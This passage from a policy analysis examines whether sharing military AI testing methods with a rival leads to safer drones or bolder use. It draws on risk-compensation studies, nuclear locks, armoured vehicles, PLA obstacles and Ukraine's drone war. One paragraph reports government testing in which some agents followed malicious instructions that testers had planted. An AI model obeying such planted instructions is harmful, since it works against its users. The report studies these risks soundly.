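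Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect in the same kind of data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices appeared to do far more good than the riskier driving did harm. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) repeated Peltzman's estimate with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls his study primitive and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also says his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases.

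Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, used data on individual drivers instead of national totals. Their sample covered 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, which could make the devices look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

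But they had not measured anyone's speed, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20 per cent. Since at most a third of the cars had airbags, they would have prevented injury in about one of those accidents, which is too small an effect to detect.

The clearest finding that riskier behavior completely offset safety improvements comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (the Formula One study) estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to safety improvements by driving faster, and an army at war might have a similar reason to use safer weapons more boldly.

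Studies of whether bicycle helmets make people take more risks have had mixed results. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker asked volunteers to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests, even though the tests involved no danger that a helmet could protect them from. Most studies of actual cycling have found no sign that helmets make people ride more dangerously.

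Studies more often find that bolder behavior offsets part of a safety measure's benefit than all of it, and some find no offset. There is little evidence that safety measures usually cause more harm than they prevent. The studies measure different things, from speed to deaths, so a single percentage would not mean much.

### Accidents per flight and the number of flights

A simple formula shows how much bolder use a safety improvement can absorb:

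Expected accidents = accident rate per use × number of uses

Suppose the rival's drones fly 1,000 times a month and have 2 accidents per 1,000 flights, so the rival can expect 2 accidents a month. If an improvement halves the accident rate and commanders then order 3,000 flights a month, the expected number rises to 3.

Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, compares such outcomes with the improvement engineers would expect if users did not change their behavior. Here they would expect one fewer accident each month. The table shows how much of that gain is lost as flights increase.

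| Flights a month after the improvement | Expected accidents | Share of the safety gain used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 200% |

The break-even point is 2,000 flights. In general, accidents stay the same if the number of uses grows by the same factor as the rate falls:

Break-even number of uses = old number of uses × old rate ÷ new rate

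The new rate must be the rate for the new flights. If commanders start sending the drones over busier roads and the rate there is 1.6 per 1,000, the break-even point drops to 1,250 flights.

Whether the rival passes that point depends on how many missions it was holding back. Winston and colleagues describe an airbag as making fast driving "cheaper", and the same reasoning applies to drones. Suppose a commander values avoiding an accident at 500 points. At the old rate of one accident per 500 flights, each flight has an expected loss of 1 point, so he orders the 1,000 missions worth more than that. At the new rate of one per 1,000, the expected loss is half a point, so he adds every mission worth between half a point and 1 point. Expected accidents fall from 2 to 1.5 if there are 500 of these added missions, but rise to 3 if there are 2,000.

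Road studies may therefore understate the danger from weapons. Few commuters would triple their driving because their car had an airbag, but an army with cheap drones could easily triple its flights. However, a commander who never worried about hitting trucks was not limiting his missions to protect them, so making the drone safer for trucks gives him no new reason to fly.

Another commander might tolerate two accidents a month and add flights until accidents returned to that rate. Psychologists call this risk homeostasis, meaning that people try to return to a preferred level of perceived risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which bolder behaviour need not cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. The study found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

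### Nuclear locks and alert levels

The same objection arose over sharing nuclear locks. In the 1960s some American officials feared that coded locks would let Soviet forces go to full alert. A government that doesn't fully trust its officers can store its warheads away from its missiles. If the warheads are locked, it can leave them on the missiles, ready to fire once the code arrives.

Experts later had a similar fear about Pakistan. They generally believed that it kept its weapons unassembled in peacetime, but with locks it might keep them assembled. RAND recounts that American policymakers expected the higher readiness to add more risk than the better control would remove.

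Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the tension between positive and negative control the "always/never" dilemma. Steps that help a weapon always work when ordered tend to make it harder to ensure that it never goes off otherwise. Feaver and his colleague Emerson Niou also saw a conflict between making new nuclear arsenals safer and discouraging states from building them.

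The usual reply is that a state will assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. Without locks, those weapons will be ready to fire when its officers are most frightened and most likely to misread a warning.

This reply depends on how much more dangerous a crisis day is than a quiet one. In an invented example, a state without locks assembles its weapons for only 10 days of crisis a year. Locks would cut the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch on any given day by 90 per cent, but the state would then keep its weapons assembled all year. If every day with assembled weapons were equally dangerous, the locks would multiply the yearly risk by 3.65. If a crisis day were 50 times as dangerous as a quiet one, the locks would cut the yearly risk by more than 80 per cent. They reduce the risk as long as a crisis day is more than about four times as dangerous as a quiet day.

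That seems likely, so the reply is fairly convincing about accidents. It is less convincing about deliberate attacks, because a rival that keeps its weapons assembled can use them with less warning.

### Radar, armour and guided bombs

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, described a similar problem with ships in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Radar let crews see other ships in fog, but owners and captains used it to keep up speed when they would once have slowed down. The best-known example is the 1956 collision between the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm near the Nantucket lightship. WorkBoat's *Learning from experience, part III* calls it a classic "radar-assisted collision", in which the two ships approached almost head-on at relatively high speed in poor visibility. Each crew had seen the other ship on radar, but the radar did not show which way that ship would turn.

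Collisions in the English Channel area rose from 60 in the eight years to May 1963 to 94 in the next eight, while radar became more common. If traffic grew by more than 57 per cent over the same period, the chance of a collision on each voyage fell even though the total rose.

The best military evidence here concerns armoured vehicles. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American army replaced many of its Humvees with MRAPs, much heavier trucks built to withstand mines. Breaking Defense (2012) quotes a Pentagon claim that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion.

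Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, looked at total deaths instead. They compared monthly deaths in a sample of American battalions as the battalions moved from light vehicles to moderately armoured and then heavily armoured ones. Moderate armour appeared to reduce deaths in infantry units, but heavy armour added little further benefit. Both this result and the Pentagon's claim could be true, because if armour halves the chance of dying in an explosion but a unit drives into twice as many explosions, the same number of soldiers die.

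Whether soldiers behaved this way is much less certain. *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2013), part of a later exchange with a critic, suggests that safer vehicles may have made troops more willing to take risks, but does not measure this. It reports strong evidence that armoured and cavalry units used their wheeled vehicles more after getting heavier ones, and made less use of tanks and other vehicles with more firepower. The enemy could also adapt by attacking soldiers on foot instead of those in vehicles.

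Another, simpler explanation is that the heaviest vehicles arrived during a fairly calm period, when there were few deaths left to prevent. Rohlfs and Sullivan's rough adjustment suggests that these vehicles would have been well worth their cost in heavier fighting. *The MRAP*, a separate study of the vehicles, concludes that the casualty data are too unreliable to determine how effective they were.

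Guided bombs have let air forces attack targets that they might otherwise have left alone because people were nearby. In May 1999 an American bomber hit its intended target in the middle of Belgrade, but the building was the Chinese embassy, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and caused a crisis with a nuclear power. NATO would probably not have dropped unguided bombs on that neighbourhood, so the accuracy of guided bombs helped make the strike possible, though it could not prevent the planners' mistake. One case can't show how often this happens.

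None of this work measures how commanders respond when a military AI system becomes safer. RAND expects more trustworthy AI to enter more military roles, which is plausible, but it gives no data to support its argument. To test this, a researcher would need an army's flight logs and accident reports from before and after an improvement to a drone, and would need to know which missions commanders had turned down because they didn't trust the drone. Armies rarely publish such records.

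### More accidents or a stronger rival

Bolder use can harm the giver by causing more accidents or by making the rival more effective, and the second can happen even while accidents fall. In the example above, the rival has 1.5 accidents a month instead of 2, but its drones make 1,500 flights instead of 1,000. If one flight in 20 finds something worth attacking, the drones now find 75 targets a month instead of 50. A neighbour that fears only an accidental war should welcome this change, but one that expects to fight the rival might prefer that it had more accidents and found fewer targets.

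RAND warns that safer AI could make China a more formidable competitor, and also that China could put systems that are only slightly safer, and still unreliable, into roles where a failure could start a crisis.

The neighbour can be in more danger even when the total number of accidents falls, because some accidents are far more dangerous than others. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 flights were near the disputed border, where the neighbour could expect 0.2 accidents a month. After the improvement, the rival flies 1,500 missions and trusts the drones enough to send 600 of them to the border. Total accidents fall from 2 to 1.5 a month, but those near the border, which the neighbour fears most, triple to 0.6.

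### Safeguards that raise trust and safeguards that restrict

A safeguard encourages bolder use when it removes the user's reason for holding back. Better recognition in smoke and a certificate that the drone has passed its tests both do this, because they make a commander trust the weapon more. A rule that only removes options usually doesn't encourage bolder use. The rule against firing near the border, for example, would keep accidents there close to zero even if flights tripled.

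The nuclear lock seems to contradict this, because officials feared it would lead to a bolder posture even though it is purely a restriction. But the lock restricts the crew, not the leader who decides how many weapons to keep ready, and that leader now trusts the crew more. A restriction is therefore less likely to encourage bolder use if it also binds the person who decides on use. For example, if the rival's ministry can lift the border rule at will, the rule binds only the ministry's operators, and the ministry may send more drones to the area.

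The giver could limit the danger by sharing safeguards in stages. It can probably use its own radar to count the rival's drone flights near the border. If the flights double after the first stage, it can withhold the next.

Knowing how to test can lead the rival to fly more or less, depending on how safe its ministry already believed the drones were. Suppose the commander with 2,000 missions worth between half a point and 1 point believes that his drones have 1 accident per 1,000 flights, when the true figure is 2. He will order 3,000 flights a month and cause 6 accidents. An accurate test would lead him to cut back to 1,000 flights, and accidents would fall to 2, although nobody had improved the drones. But if he had believed the rate was 4 per 1,000, the same test would give him a reason to fly more.

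## Whether reliability is what holds back a lagging state

Better testing will lead the rival to fly more drones only if doubts about their reliability are keeping them grounded. If the rival is short of cameras, crews or secure radios, learning from another state how to test an image model will not fix the shortage.

### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits output, so only easing it raises output. A bakery with flour for 500 loaves but oven space for 200 can bake only 200, and more flour won't increase output.

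Suppose the rival can build 1,000 drones, but its commanders trust them only in open country with little traffic, where they can use only 200. The giver then shares its testing methods, and the rival's testers use them to find other conditions in which the drones are reliable. Commanders can now use 600 drones, three times as many, although the model is no better at telling tanks from trucks.

If a drone needs a sensor, a crew and its commander's trust before it can fly, the scarcest of these sets the limit:

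Usable drones = the smallest of the numbers that sensors, crews and trust allow

| Binding constraint before the help | Sensors for | Crews for | Trusted before → after | Usable before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, with plenty of everything else | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 → 600 | 200 → 600 |
| Trust, with few crews | 1,000 | 350 | 200 → 600 | 200 → 350 |
| Sensors | 200 | 1,000 | 200 → 600 | 200 → 200 |

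In the second row, crews become the limit once commanders trust 350 drones. The giver therefore needs to know what would limit the rival next, as well as what limits it now. In the third row, the same help adds nothing, at least until the rival uses the money it saved on testing to buy more sensors.

Some factors multiply one another instead. If the radio link holds on 80 per cent of flights and the model detects 90 per cent of tanks, the drone finds 72 per cent of the tanks on its route, and improving either figure raises the result. Help with repairing the model therefore makes each drone more effective even when the supply of sensors limits the number of drones, while help with testing alone adds strength mainly by changing what commanders are willing to use.

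Delays follow a similar rule. If the rival spends 12 months on testing while it spends 18 months fitting new radios, cutting the testing to 6 months doesn't get the drones to the front any sooner. But if it has to fit the radios before testing begins, the same cut saves 6 months.

### What Chinese military writers complain about

Researchers have published a good deal on what holds back military AI in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. In 59 of them, officers, defence engineers and academics described obstacles to military AI. Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead.

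They worried about testing, pointing out that nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that trials are expensive, and that China lacked standards for them. Some wanted standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. But they also complained about sensors, radio links and data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others noted that China had little realistic data for training a model, because it had not fought a war for over four decades and its exercises were much milder than combat.

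Bresnick doesn't claim that these perceptions match reality. Many of the writers probably know little about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed some criticism. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, he also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, so an article calling for better test standards counted as evidence that existing ones were poor. This is reasonable but may exaggerate the problem. He adds that American forces seem to face many of the same difficulties, so complaints about these difficulties can't by themselves explain why one army is behind the other.

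In the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main obstacles in these articles are scarce data, weak algorithms, officers who know too little about AI, and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Some writers also fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users overlook them.

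Testing is not one of the study's main headings. The PLA may have improved its testing since 2022, or the two studies may have sorted similar complaints differently. Chinese researchers are working on the data problem themselves by generating artificial data and adapting models with small samples.

### From complaints to delays

Writers may complain about an obstacle that isn't delaying anything. To show that distrust is holding back a weapon, a researcher would have to find finished weapons that commanders refuse to use. Wang and colleagues found many reports of the PLA using AI in logistics, education and simulated training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate several machines. Distrust would produce this pattern, since a mistake in a warehouse does less harm than one in combat, but so would secrecy or weapons that don't work yet.

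Procurement records give a better idea of what the PLA is doing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests reviewed had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes. Distrust doesn't seem to have stopped the PLA from trying out many prototypes quickly, although it can buy a prototype without trusting it in battle. The requests don't show whether the projects produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA adopted it.

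Probasco and colleagues also suggest that the PLA is interested in decision-support AI partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Distrust can therefore speed adoption too. A general who compares software with officers he rates poorly may accept a system that another army would reject.

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes causes of delay that have little to do with AI. PLA leaders said that slow updates to doctrine had held back joint operations. The army issued one generation of doctrine in 1999 and began the next only in 2020. Corruption investigations have also spread through most of the defence industry, and at least 26 top and former managers of state arms suppliers are under investigation or have lost their posts.

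The Pentagon also judged that China's leaders were unsure in 2024 whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an American general gave the same assessment in April 2026. The leaders' doubt is about a whole campaign, so it is weak evidence about AI.

Whether a shortage of chips holds a state back seems to depend on the system. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, writes that China still relies on foreign chips for its most advanced AI, and that American export controls have slowed it to some degree. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from a CSET project, cites a PLA request for a system that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. A chip shortage could limit such software. It is less likely to limit a drone's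 own recognition model, since Camus and colleagues needed only a few hours to train a model to recognise vehicles in radar images.

The PLA may also find it hard to make products from its many suppliers work together. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 organisations among the winners.

| Possible constraint | What Chinese writers report | What purchases and official assessments add |
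|---|---|---|
| Trust and testing | Few standards for tests; models that users can't explain or predict | Many quick prototypes, but no evidence of finished weapons waiting for approval |
| Combat data | No recent war, and exercises that are too mild | Requests for systems to collect and manage data |
| Chips | A need for chips made in China | Attempts to buy advanced chips designed in the United States |
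| Model quality | Algorithms that do badly with little data | Access to the work of a strong commercial sector |
| Communications | Jamming, delays and too little bandwidth | Requests for networks that link drones in a swarm |
| Integration | Equipment developed without common standards | A very large number of suppliers |
| Training and doctrine | Officers who know too little about AI | Slow updates to doctrine, and demand for software to support weak officers |

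Distrust is a plausible obstacle for the PLA, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. The main obstacle may also differ between systems. For example, it could be data for an underwater drone and doctrine for software used in a joint headquarters.

### What armies at war put up with

A state in a desperate war may not wait for reliable weapons. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit the intended target.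 The figure fell to 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions the unit had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming.

Armies accept such results because the drones are cheap:

Cost per hit = price of one weapon ÷ share that hit

At an assumed price of $500 and a hit rate of 20 per cent, each hit costs $2,500. Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, costs roughly $100,000. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that Russian jamming had reduced the shell's hit rate to below 10 per cent, and that Ukraine had stopped using it. At 10 per cent, each hit would cost roughly $1 million. So even a country fighting for its survival may give up an unreliable weapon if it is expensive enough.

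These armies tolerated weapons that miss, whereas the neighbour in the drone example fears an attack on the wrong vehicle. Soldiers may also tolerate such mistakes on a front line that most civilians have left, but hit rates can't show whether they do. Most drones in the war were also still under manual control and did not coordinate with one another, as Wang and colleagues noted in March 2026.

Ukraine used AI where jamming made human control unreliable. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone descends towards its target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight had raised the success rate from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. The pilot typically picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on it. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, so the real gain may be smaller. But communications seem to have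 been the main constraint here, and the software was worth using even if it made mistakes, because drones without it usually failed.

A ministry might hold back unreliable drones in peacetime but use them in war. Suppose it values a month's use of its stored drones at 10 points in peacetime and 200 in war, and expects accidents in that month to do 30 points of harm in either case. It would leave the drones in storage in peacetime and send them out at once in war. If better testing let crews avoid the worst conditions and cut the expected harm to 5 points, the ministry would start using the drones in peacetime. In war, the testing would not affect its decision, though it would still prevent accidents.

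Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to how long the PLA would keep a weapon of doubtful reliability in storage today, but a better guide to what it would do once it was fighting.

### A small gap in models and a large gap in testing

A state can lag in one part of military AI but not another. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. Probasco and colleagues (February 2026) call China competitive in language models and a leader in face recognition, which has more in common with the drone's task than language models do.

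Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all of these Chinese models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download their parameters. The estimate is based on general benchmarks, so it doesn't show how far behind China is in military tasks such as recognising tanks.

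Two armies can have nearly equal models but differ widely in how well they test them, because an army can download a model in an afternoon but may need years to build test ranges, label pictures and train testers whom commanders trust. The testing gap can also be small, either because both armies use the same public methods or because both test badly. The latter is plausible, since Bresnick found similar difficulties on the two sides.

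Models of similar ability can also differ in how easily they go wrong. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to prevail, so independent replication would be useful.

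How long an army takes to test and approve a model can matter more than the gap between models. Suppose the rival's best model is always 7 months behind the giver's, and the giver takes 12 months to approve a new model for its drones. Then:

Rival's lag in the field = lag in models + rival's approval time − giver's approval time

| Rival's approval time | Rival's models in the field |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 19 months behind |
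| 12 months | 7 months behind |
| 3 months | 2 months ahead |

If the giver helped the rival cut its approval time from 24 months to 12, the rival's lag in the field would fall from 19 months to 7, even with no improvement in anyone's models. In the last row, the rival gets ahead by testing for only three months. Distrust isn't holding that rival back, and if it is skipping necessary tests, its neighbours have the most to gain from better testing.

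### When distrust delays fielding

Assurance help strengthens a rival most when the rival has finished weapons but doesn't trust them enough to use them. But it may also prevent a rushed deployment then. If war seemed near, the ministry with 800 drones in store would probably release them all, knowing little about where they make mistakes and relying on crews who had hardly flown them. If the ministry had received help earlier, its commanders would already be using 600 and would know which weather and roads to avoid.

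The help therefore gives the rival 400 more usable drones in peacetime but perhaps none in war, when it would have used all 1,000 anyway. The rival would still gain something in war, because its crews would have practised with more of the drones and would waste fewer missiles. It might also fly the extra drones more boldly in peacetime. A state giving the help should worry more about the 400 drones if it expects a surprise attack than if it expects a slow crisis, in which the rival would have time to empty its depots.

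If the rival is short of sensors, better testing adds little to its force but can make the 200 drones it does fly safer. This is the best outcome for the state that shares its testing knowledge, provided the rival uses it. A ministry that never waits for test results may ignore better tests, in which case sharing the knowledge prevents no accidents.

The giver could look for several signs of which case it faces:

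- If finished drones are piling up in depots, the shortage is probably in trust, crews or radios. If half-built drones are waiting in the factory, it is probably in parts.
- If units fly only in daylight and away from traffic, their commanders may doubt the model. If they fly only close to a radio mast, the link is a more likely problem.
- If the army approves the drone for a new kind of terrain and flights there rise within weeks, approval was the obstacle.
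- If flights multiply within days of a crisis beginning, the drones and crews were available all along.

Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the PLA's field tests, exercises and deployments to see which research ideas reach its units. A state sharing assurance knowledge would need such records from before and after a change in testing to judge whether unreliability had been holding back deployment. Stored drones alone are weak evidence of distrust, because an army may trust its drones completely and still keep most of them in reserve for a war.
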